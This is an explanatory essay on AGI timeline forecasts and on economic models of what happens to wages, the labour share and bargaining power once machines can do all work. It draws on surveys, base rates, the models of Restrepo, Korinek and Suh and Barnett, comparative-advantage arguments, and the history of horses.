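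A much smaller poll gave far earlier dates. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published on AI, including in unreviewed preprints. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, a total of 66%. The poll's definition of AGI was easier to meet than AI Impacts', since it required only performing a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. The respondents had also seen GPT-6 Astra, while AI Impacts' respondents had answered before GPT-5 existed. With so few respondents, the poll is weak evidence about AI researchers in general.

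The Cybernews poll gives some indication of how long people who think AGI needs new ideas expect to wait for it, which the AAAI survey did not. In the poll, 52.4% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough and 66% expected AGI within five years, so at least 18% must have held both views.

Even careful pollsters can misreport what a forecast means. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would later judge that a given scenario best matched events, but at first reported the answers as the scenario's probability. It corrected the report after readers objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. The two numbers can differ widely, since someone who is 90% sure that progress will be moderate might still expect a third of the panel to call it rapid.

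### Assumptions about the pace

Christiano's estimate and AI Impacts' task question both leave out the possibility that something slows AI down. Legg made a similar exception when he said that AGI could well arrive on his schedule if "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war", quoted in IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* (2023). By September 2026, a deliberate slowdown was also a real possibility. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for slower releases of the most advanced models, and Legg said the idea was worth considering.

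To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a reader has to estimate how likely the condition is. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2030 is 50% if nobody slows AI development and 20% if somebody does, and the chance of a slowdown is 40%. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%. Two people could agree on every technical question and still disagree about the date because only one expects governments to slow development.

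Forecasters also differ over which past trends they extrapolate, and some use recent trends in computing power or in what models can do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI will be able to complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The 2026 review of the field found that forecasts based on computing power and those from prediction markets both centred on the 2030s.

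Others start from base rates, meaning how often comparable things have happened before. The simplest version is Laplace's rule of succession. If n years have passed without an event, the chance that it happens in the next k years is:

P = k / (n + k + 1)

AI research is often dated from a workshop in 1956, so the calculation counts 70 years without AGI. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is then 10/81, or about 12%, and the chance reaches 50% after 71 years, in 2097. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson refined the method to allow for growth in research and computing, and estimated the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%.

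The rule uses no information about what AI can now do, and its result depends heavily on the starting date. If the relevant effort began in 2012, when large neural networks started to win image-recognition contests, n is 14 and the 50% date is 2041. Base rates warn against treating every advance as the last one needed, but they give little reason to be confident in a late date when direct measurements show rapid progress.

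### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected the best system to score about 13% by June 2022, but it scored 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced such results in July 2025.

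Surveyed researchers appear to have made the same kind of error. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported a combined forecast of at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to download and fine-tune a large language model by itself by 2028. Agents that now complete AI research tasks lasting hours or days can very probably do this already. Researchers' date for machines that do every task has also moved 19 years earlier in eight years, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their own next revision, so this pattern is some reason to think that 2042 is still too late. Hassabis has said that he is "updating nearer and nearer", and if he expects to go on doing so, he too should name an earlier date now.

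Predictions of broad ability have more often been too early. Herbert Simon's prediction for 1985 is the classic example. In April 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025. In autumn 2025 the best AI agent completed one in forty of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, is a more instructive miss because it included dated numbers. In it, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. The scenario had agents scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by the middle of 2025, but the best published score that summer was about 75%. When the project graded its predictions for 2025, it found that progress had run at about 65% of the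 predicted pace. At that rate, the 23 months from publication to the superhuman programmer would become 35, ending in about March 2028. However, the grade covers only 2025, and METR later found that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

A one-year error is small compared with the errors in the other direction. A forecaster in 2022 who assumed that AI would advance much faster than experts expected would have predicted AI's results on mathematics tests well, but would have been less accurate about whether AI could replace a freelancer in 2025. This record therefore supports early dates more strongly for definitions of AGI based on test performance than for those based on jobs, which matter more to the obsolescence argument.

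In 2011, when the usual guess was that AGI was 50 to 100 years away, Legg gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He based the forecast on expected growth in computing power and data, and he has barely changed it since. If minimal AGI has not arrived by 2028, that will not refute a 50% forecast, but he will have to explain what he missed by relying on those trends.

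## What happens to wages when machines can do all work

Whenever AGI arrives, its effect on wages will depend largely on what it costs to run, because a machine's cost limits what people can earn for the same work. As a formula, this ceiling on wages is:

w ≤ c × p

- w is a worker's hourly wage.
- c is the compute a machine needs to do what the worker does in an hour.
- p is the price of a unit of compute.

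*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. To use hypothetical figures, if a machine needs 10¹⁶ operations a second to do a translator's job, and a chip performing 10¹⁵ rents for $2 an hour, the machine needs ten chips and the translator's wage cannot stay above $20 an hour. If the rental price falls tenfold, this ceiling drops to $2. If the job instead takes 10¹⁸ operations a second, the machine needs 1,000 chips and the ceiling is $2,000, or $200 after the price cut. Better algorithms also lower the ceiling, because they reduce the number of operations the job requires.

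*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) uses the same rule in a model of a whole economy. For work that AI can do, firms pay the wage or the price of AI, whichever is lower. Once AI is cheaper than workers, all the workers it replaces take jobs producing AI.

Trammell and Korinek (2023) argue in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that as long as somebody can build machines that do all work at some fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make those machines profitable. Suppose a translator earns $40 for work that a machine could do for $2,000. The machine would not limit her wage now, but if her wage grew by 2% a year, it would reach $2,000 in about 198 years, even if machines never got any cheaper.

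How well the translator could live depends on what the wage ceiling buys, not on its dollar amount. Suppose a week's groceries take ten hours of human work to produce, or the compute needed to do ten hours of the translator's job. If the ceiling is $20 an hour, the groceries cost $200, and if it is $2, they cost $20. Either way, an hour's pay at the ceiling buys a tenth of them. Whether workers become poorer depends on how many goods a unit of compute can buy, and working that out requires a model of everything else the compute could be used for.

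### Restrepo's economy with AGI

Restrepo's model supplies that price. For each kind of work, the amount that gets done is:

X = L + Q/α

- L is the number of hours that people spend on it.
- Q is the compute that firms use for it.
- α is the compute that replaces one hour of a person's work, like c in the wage ceiling. If no machine can do the work, α is infinite.

He assumes that α becomes finite for every kind of valuable work, which is his definition of AGI, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. The model includes manual work, for which Q covers energy as well as computing. It also includes therapy, which he gives a high α because a machine would need extra compute to make up for its lack of human touch.

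Restrepo then separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. If the amount of this work stays fixed while everything else expands, its price rises without limit. People value supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts and customer support, but the economy can grow without more of it, and its price doesn't have to rise very far. He offers these examples only as illustrations, because the boundary between the two depends on what people will want in future.

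Suppose that a million people drove all the delivery lorries. As growing compute produced more goods, firms would bid against each other for the drivers. The price of a delivery would rise until it exceeded the cost of the compute that could replace a driver, and firms would then automate. The price of having a waiter bring the food might never rise that far. In the model, firms therefore automate all bottleneck work, such as driving, but may leave some supplementary work, such as waiting tables, to people. A comparative advantage in driving would not protect the drivers, because a fixed number of them could not deliver an ever-growing quantity of goods.

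Once compute does part of every kind of bottleneck work, one can count people as extra compute. A driver whose hour of work replaces 50 units of compute frees those 50 units for something else. If all work is bottleneck work, total output is:

Y = A × (Q + H)

- A is the output that one more unit of compute adds.
- Q is now the economy's total compute.
- H is the compute that it would take to replace the whole workforce.

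Before AGI, extra compute was of limited use without people to do the tasks it could not do. After AGI, output is linear in compute and labour, so an extra unit of compute adds the same amount of output regardless of how many people work. This result requires constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output.

A worker adds to output whatever the compute she saves can produce. In a competitive market, her wage therefore settles at A, the price of a unit of compute in goods, times the amount of compute that would replace her. This is the same wage ceiling as before. If she can do one job that would take 50 units of compute an hour and another that would take 200, she should choose the second, and her hourly wage will be 200 × A. Workers in supplementary jobs that firms have not automated earn less than the cost of the compute that would replace them, because firms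 would replace anyone paid more than that.

The labour share shrinks because H stays fixed while Q grows. If H is 100 units and Q is 900, workers receive 100/1,000, or 10%, of all income. If Q then grows to 99,900, output is a hundred times larger and each worker earns the same as before, but the labour share falls to 0.1%.

Restrepo's figures also show that this could be far away. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, based on a 2023 estimate. That is the brainpower of between 1,000 and 100,000 people. Capacity has grown since, and software may need much less computing than a brain to do a particular job. But AI that needed as much computing as a brain could still replace only a tiny part of the world's workforce. Running "any number of copies", which is part of the cost premise, would require far more computing capacity or much better algorithms.

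### Wages compared with a world without AGI

Restrepo concludes that total wages would be at least as high with AGI as before it. He imagines a zone without AGI, where a representative group of workers produces everything in the old way and so produces as much per person as before. If workers in the rest of the economy earned less than the old wage, moving some of them into the zone would raise total output. But competitive markets already make output as large as possible, so workers outside the zone must earn at least the old wage.

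If he is right, and people could live on their wages before AGI, AGI cannot push the average wage below the cost of living. An AI that costs $2 an hour would satisfy the cost premise only if $2 bought less than a person needs, and in his model goods would also become cheap.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Markets must be competitive, returns to scale must be constant and, most importantly, compute and human skill must be the only scarce resources. If people in the zone also needed land, they would have to bid for it against the owners of AGI, and Restrepo accepts that the argument would then fail. He adds that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. The result also covers only total wages, so a particular group of workers could lose badly while others gained.

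His comparison also starts from an economy with no compute, but people today are productive partly because they work with machines. Trammell and Korinek show how workers could lose those machines. In their example, investors can put capital into robots that work alone or into equipment for people. When robots improve, investors move capital out of the equipment, and people produce less. If a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people goes to the owners of equipment, workers' own productivity has to grow half as fast as the robots' to keep wages steady.

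Wages could also keep growing. In a second version of Restrepo's model, AGI does scientific research, which makes both compute and people more productive. Output then grows faster than compute, and his equations imply that wages grow too. Suppose compute grows by 20% a year and β, which measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, is 2. Technology and wages then grow by 20/2 = 10% a year and output by 30%. The labour share still approaches zero.

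Until machines can do all work, the path of wages depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually as they acquire more of it, and total wages rise throughout. If the obstacle is a missing algorithm, a breakthrough can automate a task suddenly. A worker who may have earned a large premium for the one task machines couldn't do then loses it at once. In this case, high wages in an occupation would not indicate that it was safe from automation.

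### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models the years before full automation in more detail. It divides all work into tiny tasks that take different amounts of compute to automate, and machines take over the simplest first. Capital in the model includes chips, robots and factories.

Automating a task raises wages by increasing output, because plentiful capital can now do what scarce labour used to do. But it also crowds workers into the remaining tasks, which lowers wages by making labour there less scarce. Investment in more capital raises wages as long as some tasks still require people. For example, a house needs both a design and laid bricks, so if machines produce more designs, builders need more bricklayers. Wages rise or fall depending on whether capital accumulates fast enough to offset the crowding.

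The table applies their equations to a simple case in which one unit of capital does as much as one worker at any task machines can do, and the wage in an economy without machines is 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 4 units of capital per worker | Wage with 16 units of capital per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 2.25 | 2.63 |
| 60% | 2.56 | 4.80 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 6.25 |
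| 90% | 1.00 | 2.72 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With four units of capital per worker, wages start at 1, more than double, and then fall back to 1 by the time machines can do 80% of tasks. At that point, so few tasks still require people that an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. With 16 units of capital per worker, the wage at 80% would be 6.25. Once machines can do all tasks, adding capital no longer raises wages.

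The last row also qualifies Restrepo's reassurance. The wage under full automation is no lower than in an economy without machines, as his argument requires, but a worker who was earning 6.25 is still worse off.

Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios, two of which involve AGI. They took the timelines for those two, five and twenty years, from an estimate that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023.

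| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish | Rise indefinitely, as output grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some hard ones always remain | Collapse early, then start to recover around year 9 |

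In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat. In the scenario with a bout of automation, wages collapse but later recover, because investment continues after they fall, and once there is enough capital, the tasks still done by people become valuable again.

If some tasks always remain unautomated, wages depend on the speed of automation. With the values Korinek and Suh use, wages grow fastest in the long run when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18% a year, investment cannot keep up and wages stop growing. These percentages depend on assumptions about saving and productivity, so they are not forecasts. Even so, workers can lose from automation that never reaches every task. In the baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted the highest possible wages would start to slow automation after year 14. Wages would then keep growing,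 but output would eventually be a tiny fraction of what it could have been.

A shortage of chips could delay the fall in wages. If a new algorithm suddenly makes many tasks automatable before anyone has built the compute to run it, wages hardly change at first. They fall as the chips arrive, and rise again only after all workers have moved out of the automated tasks. So stable wages just after a breakthrough would be weak evidence that it was harmless.

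The model assumes the set of elementary tasks never changes. New jobs, such as writing prompts for chatbots, only combine old tasks in new ways, so machines that can do all the old tasks can do the new jobs too. This is the weak point in Togelius's argument that people will always move on to newly invented work. But nobody has a list of the elementary tasks, and a machine that could do each one separately might still be unable to combine them as a job requires.

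*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, uses a related model to look at the years to 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, annual economic growth reaches 15%, and the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in all other occupations are 34% higher, because AI makes building work and other manual jobs more valuable without doing them. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which would put those jobs at risk too. Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for their scenarios.

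### How easily AI can replace labour

These models give different answers partly because they assume different elasticities of substitution between labour and AI, usually written σ. If AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use about σ% more AI per worker.

When AI becomes cheaper relative to labour, the labour share falls if σ is above 1 and rises if σ is below 1. For example, if the price of AI halves while wages stay the same and σ is 2, firms use four times as much AI per worker, so they spend twice as much on AI for each dollar of wages. If σ is 0.5, they use only about 1.4 times as much AI per worker, so they spend less on AI for each dollar of wages than before.

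Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, finds that better AI raises wages as long as σ is below 1/α, where α here means the share of income that goes to ordinary physical capital. If that share is a third, the threshold is 3, so when σ is between 1 and 3, wages rise while the labour share falls. Trammell and Korinek show that if capital is plentiful enough, it can raise wages even when σ is higher. An immense amount of capital makes human work more valuable unless people and machines are perfect substitutes, which means that σ is infinite.

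Data from a time when machines could do only some tasks cannot show what σ would be with AGI, so past estimates of σ do not establish that wages are safe. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, and the estimates they cite range from below 1 to above 1. Their figure describes how easily one task can replace another, such as more design for less bricklaying. In Korinek and Suh's model, people and machines are perfect substitutes at any task that machines can do. Once machines can do every task, they are perfect substitutes for people in the whole economy, however badly one task replaces another. Every row of the wage table uses a σ of 0.5 between tasks, and wages still fall back to 1.

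### Evidence that a lower labour share can raise wages

Wages rise even as labour's share of income falls if output per hour grows faster than the share shrinks. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on capital per hour of labour. Automation raises wages until the labour share falls to that level, and lowers them after that.

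One study of twelve industrialised countries estimates that the labour share in all twelve is above the level that would maximise wages. For the United States, it finds that a 1% fall in the share, say from 60% to 59.4%, raises the average wage by 2.4%. It attributes about 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. In the other eleven countries, the share rose slightly after 1995, which held wages back.

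The size of the American effect seems to depend on the unit used to measure labour. In the simplest version of the model, a 1% fall in the labour share changes wages by about λ × ln(k) − 1 per cent, where λ is the labour share and k is the capital per hour worked. With a share of 62% and $180 of capital per hour, which is roughly what the estimate implies, wages rise by 2.2%. If labour is measured in minutes, k becomes $3 and wages fall by 0.3%. The figure of 2.4% is a poor basis for predictions, because the choice of units should not determine whether automation helps workers. The general result that a lower labour share can go with higher wages does not depend on this estimate.

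The data also cover only modest automation. One official series shows the American labour share falling from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, still far above the 3% or 0.1% that AGI could produce. The estimated elasticities between labour and capital were 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other countries, far from perfect substitution. Autor and Kausik's equation gives a wage of zero when the labour share is zero and capital per hour is fixed, so wages must start to fall at some labour share between the observed levels and zero. Their result applies to the part of the wage table where wages are still rising. It is good evidence that a fall in the labour share isn't always bad for workers, but we can learn little from it about full automation.

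It also applies only when technology or investment causes the fall. If the share falls because employers have gained market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too.

### Which kind of obsolescence each model supports

Of the four meanings of "obsolete", a labour share near zero gets the most support from these models.

| Model | Labour share near zero | Wages too low to live on | No paid jobs | No bargaining power |
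|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrepo | Yes | Not on average, if compute and skill are the only scarce resources | No | Yes, since growth no longer needs labour |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | Yes | Possible; wages collapse to what an equivalent machine earns | No; everyone works | Suggested, since machines can do every task |
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | No | No | No | No |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | No; 45% in 2030 | No | No, but nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed | Not modelled |
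| Autor and Kausik | No; it falls from a high level | No; average wages rise | Not modelled | Not modelled |

The strongest case that workers would lose bargaining power comes from Restrepo's model. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but that with AGI "we would not be missed". The lost wages would be such a small part of national income that hardly anyone else would notice. Who received the rest of that income would depend on who owned the compute.

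The models are least informative about jobs, because Restrepo, like Korinek and Suh, assumes that wages adjust until everyone who offers to work is employed. In reality, the wage at which a firm would prefer a person to a machine might be below the legal minimum or too low to cover the bus fare to work. The models therefore cannot show that people would take jobs at that wage.

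## Whether people could still earn a living by trade with machines

A person can have a job and still earn too little to buy enough food, so machines could make human work nearly worthless without causing mass unemployment. Economists usually answer this concern with comparative advantage, which Herbert Simon applied to computers in 1960. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) and *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (Tabarrok, 2025) revive the argument for AGI. Both assume, for the sake of argument, that AI becomes better than people at every task. They argue that because compute is limited, its owners will use it where it earns most and leave people the work in which AI's advantage is smallest.

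### Why the weaker producer still has work

Suppose that machines and people can both make engineering drawings and give medical consultations.

| | Drawings per hour | Consultations per hour | Drawings given up for each consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The machine makes drawings 40 times as fast as a person and gives consultations 5 times as fast. If a person switches from drawings to consultations for an hour, the economy loses 1 drawing and gains 2 consultations. The machine can then give 2 fewer consultations and use the fifth of an hour this frees to make 8 drawings. Patients get as many consultations as before, and there are 7 more drawings.

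The same reasoning works for other figures. Suppose a machine can do *a* drawings or *b* consultations an hour, and a person can do *c* drawings or *d* consultations. If the person stops drawing and takes over consultations from the machine, the switch yields *d* × *a*/*b* − *c* extra drawings an hour. This is positive whenever *a*/*b* is greater than *c*/*d*. If *a*/*b* is smaller, the person should do the drawings instead.

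Both sides can gain from the trade. If a consultation trades for 3 drawings, the person gets 6 drawings for an hour's work instead of 1, and the machine's owner gives up 3 drawings for a consultation instead of 4.

Tabarrok adds that the incomes of less skilled workers have risen over three centuries, even though population growth, cities and better transport have exposed them to competition from many millions of people who are better than them at everything. A later essay, *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025), attributes the rise mainly to better technology and more capital, not to comparative advantage. The more skilled competitors also had to earn enough to live on, whereas an employer might be able to run a machine for less than that.

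### Following the wage down

The theorem shows that human work keeps some value, but it sets no lower limit on that value. People who go hungry today also have a comparative advantage in something. A commenter on Tabarrok's essay pointed out that about 20% of people in Africa are undernourished.

The theorem also depends on something keeping the better producer from expanding. In the example that made it famous, Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), supposed that England needed 100 men for a year to make some cloth and 120 to make some wine, while Portugal needed 90 for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine. Portugal was better at both, but it gained by making wine and buying English cloth. Ricardo added that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would do better still if the capital and labour moved to Portugal and made both goods there.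 He thought people's reluctance to leave home or send their money abroad prevented this. The owner of an AI system does not face this obstacle, because copying the system directly expands the better producer.

To see how copying affects wages, suppose machines are scarce at first and an hour of machine time rents for $400. A drawing then costs $10 and a consultation $40, so a person who gives two consultations an hour can earn up to $80. If the chips, buildings and electricity for an hour of machine time cost only $5, investors will keep adding machines until the rent falls close to $5. Suppose also that a worker's food and housing cost $60 a day.

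| Rent for an hour of machine time | Price of a consultation | Highest hourly wage | Pay for an eight-hour day | Covers $60 of food and housing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $40 | $80 | $640 | Yes |
| $100 | $10 | $20 | $160 | Yes |
| $37.50 | $3.75 | $7.50 | $60 | Just |
| $5 | $0.50 | $1 | $8 | No |

In every row, people still have a comparative advantage in consultations, and an hour's pay buys 2 consultations or 8 drawings. If food and housing prices fell as fast as the wage, the worker would be no poorer. If food and housing still cost $60 a day, the worker could not live on the wage in the last row, however many hours of work were available.

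Smith answers that no amount of compute can make comparative advantage irrelevant, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more done, and so the value of AI's best uses keeps rising. This argument holds if the supply of compute cannot keep up with demand. But if anyone can add machine time for $5 an hour, the price will not stay much above $5, however valuable the best uses are. Tap water is cheap for the same reason, even though people need it to live.

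Smith accepts that his argument needs a limit of this kind, one that restricts AI but not people, such as a shortage of compute or legal limits on the land and energy that data centres may use. When he republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that he had called well-paid work possible, not certain. He also cites Rock's law, that the cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years, but this does not by itself make compute expensive. Korinek and Suh note that the performance of leading chips has doubled about every two years. At these rates, after twelve years a new factory would cost 8 times as much and its chips would be 64 times as powerful. If it made as many chips as before, the factory cost per unit of compute would fall to an eighth.

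Wages can fall well before AI is better than everyone at everything. In a small simulated economy, Imas and colleagues let firms staffed by minimal AGI compete with fourteen people. All fourteen kept their jobs, but specialists' wages fell by 30% and coordinators' wages by 46%.

### Barnett's argument from fixed resources

Food and housing need land and energy, so they may not become cheaper as fast as compute. Matthew Barnett builds his case for very low wages on this in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He defines AGI as technology that can replace people in all work, including physical work, and treats each machine as an extra worker. A simple version of his model is:

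Y = A × F^0.3 × (P + M)^0.7

- Y is total output.
- A is the level of technology.
- F is the amount of a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land.
- P is the number of people working, and M is the number of machines, counted as the workers they could replace.
- The exponents are illustrative. They mean that owners of the resource receive 30% of all income and that people and machines share the other 70%.

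In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds:

w = 0.7 × A × F^0.3 / (P + M)^0.3

If machines increase the total number of workers a thousandfold while A and F stay the same, output grows about 126-fold. But the wage is divided by 1,000^0.3, or about 8, so it falls to about 13% of its old level. A would have to rise about eightfold to keep the wage where it was.

Even then, an hour's wage would rent only a thousandth as much land as before, though it would buy as many ordinary goods. An eightfold rise in A would make output a thousand times larger than at the start, and land rents would rise in proportion. A larger rise in A would not let workers rent more land, because it would increase wages and rents by the same percentage. Workers would need technology that saves land in particular, such as crops that yield far more per hectare or much taller housing.

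Barnett compares this with the world before the Industrial Revolution, when population growth kept wages near subsistence. Wages could not stay below that level for long, because people died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. AGI would remove this floor, since machines can keep working at a wage on which people would starve. The energy an AGI needs would set the minimum instead. He expects this to be lower than what a person needs for the same output, because people tire, lose concentration, forget things and did not evolve for modern jobs.

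Wages could also fall early, if AI multiplies faster than the roads and factories it works with. Doubling the American railway network would take years of planning and permits, while the world's compute doubles every few years. This shortage would be temporary, because AI could help build the missing infrastructure.

Barnett guesses that wages have roughly a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence by 2045 and a two-in-three chance by 2125. These odds are his judgement and do not come from the formula. They also concern only wages, and he is broadly optimistic that people could live on investments, public payments or charity.

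### Technology, substitutes and cheaper goods

Barnett agrees that better technology could keep wages high for many years. Under the formula, if the number of workers rose a thousandfold over 20 years, technology (A) would have to improve about eightfold, or 11% a year, to hold wages steady. *The Economics of Transformative AI* puts technological progress since the Industrial Revolution at 1.5% to 2% a year, and at that rate an eightfold improvement takes 105 to 140 years. Better technology could therefore keep wages up only if AI made research much faster. In one extension of their model, Korinek and Suh let machines do the research, and technology and wages then rise ever faster. But that version leaves out fixed resources, which they expect to eventually hold back both production and research.

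Barnett argues that technology must eventually stop improving. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This argument is convincing for the distant future, but it doesn't show whether the limit will matter within a century.

People can also find substitutes for a scarce resource. Land was the main limit on output in farming societies, and industry made it less important by producing goods with machines. Such substitution would lower the exponent on F in the formula. With an exponent of 0.1 instead of 0.3, a thousandfold rise in workers would halve the wage, and doubling A would restore it.

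Even with a small exponent, a fixed resource can stop wages from rising. Korinek and Suh gave a fixed resource a 10% share in their business-as-usual scenario, in which wages would otherwise rise forever. Wages then peaked after about 10 years, and after 25 years an extra worker was worth no more than an extra unit of capital. The fixed resource made each further investment less profitable, so capital grew too slowly to keep labour scarce.

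A third reply is that machines make goods cheaper. In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2019) show that, under assumptions they consider plausible, new technology raises average wages if the prices of investment goods, such as machinery, fall relative to those of consumer goods. Prices have moved this way. But economists typically assume constant returns to scale, meaning that output grows in proportion to labour and capital. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* explains that a shortage of land and other natural resources could make output grow less than this, while the greater specialisation possible in a larger economy could make it grow more. Cheap machinery is a good sign for wages as long as land and energy do not become the main expense.

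### What happened to the horses

The economist Wassily Leontief thought that the same would happen to people as to horses, whose role in production was "first diminished and then eliminated". Brynjolfsson and McAfee report in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, but had fallen to 3 million by 1960.

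For most of the nineteenth century, new machines created work for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how a railway cut the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But trains brought more goods and passengers to the stations, and horses carried them the rest of the way. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Someone who studied those fifty years could reasonably have concluded that machines increased the demand for horses.

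The internal combustion engine was different because it could eventually do nearly all of a horse's jobs, but it replaced horses slowly. In 1915 a tractor maker assured farmers in a booklet that they would always need some horses for light work, and even in 1940 most American farms had horses or mules but no tractor.

Comparative advantage did not keep horses in work. In the same article's example, a horse can plough 1 acre a day or move 5 ton-miles of freight (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or move 50 ton-miles. The horse should plough, because each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to move another 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse costs to keep each day, the farmer does better without it.

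The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because tractors did not need it, but the number of horses kept falling. One possible reason is that stabling, veterinary care and the farmer's time did not become cheaper in the same way. Housing might have the same effect for people if it stayed expensive while food and software became cheap.

Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, observed that as tractors replaced horses, output per horse rose because the harvest was divided by fewer horses. This made horses look more productive even as they became less worth keeping. Rising output per worker could mislead us about people's prospects in the same way.

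Economists have given several reasons why people might fare better than horses did. One is that people, unlike horses, can move into new kinds of work. *The Race Between Man and Machine* argues that people have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks, so new tasks can replace the jobs machines take. Like Togelius's argument, this fails if AGI learns new tasks as readily as people do. Tabarrok argues that engines were better than horses by about the same factor at everything, whereas AI's advantage over people varies widely between tasks. This makes specialisation more useful and could keep human wages higher for longer, though not necessarily high enough to cover a person's upkeep.

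Other differences between people and horses would remain even if machines could do every job. People own property, so some of the income from machines goes to them. They also vote, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that they can revolt. Horses had no say in how their owners used the money saved by tractors. These differences are good reasons to doubt that people would starve, but their work could still lose its value.

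Consumer demand helps workers only if customers want something that people can supply at a wage they can live on. Demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century without helping horses, because engines met it. Businesses need customers, but they can prosper without selling to people who have no wages, property or public payments to spend.

### The quantities that decide the dispute

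Smith and Barnett disagree more about how scarce machines will be relative to land and energy than about economic theory. Smith's case is strongest while compute can replace only a small part of the workforce. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) estimates the world's AI compute at about 10²² operations a second.

The table below shows how many workers that much compute could replace, using three estimates of the compute needed per worker. Two are the brain estimates that Restrepo cites. The third is much lower, roughly what a language model with 100 billion parameters uses to write 50 tokens a second. The table assumes a workforce of about 3.6 billion people and chips like Nvidia's H100, which perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and use up to 700 watts. It leaves out idle time, cooling and robot bodies.

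| Operations per second to replace a worker | Workers that 10²² operations a second could replace | Power for each machine worker | Doublings of compute before machines outnumber people a thousand to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1 billion | 7 watts | 12 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 million | 7,000 watts | 22 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10,000 | 700,000 watts | 28 |

The figures in the first row would be bad for wages. A human body uses about 100 watts, so a machine that did the same work on 7 watts would cost far less to run than a person costs to keep alive. But a thousand such machines for every worker would use about 25 terawatts, somewhat more than the world uses today.

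In the second row, the same number of machines would need more than a thousand times the energy the world uses now, so energy would run short long before there were that many. This partly supports Smith, because machines would stay scarce and expensive. But people need energy too, and Smith acknowledges that AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until others could not afford fuel or food.

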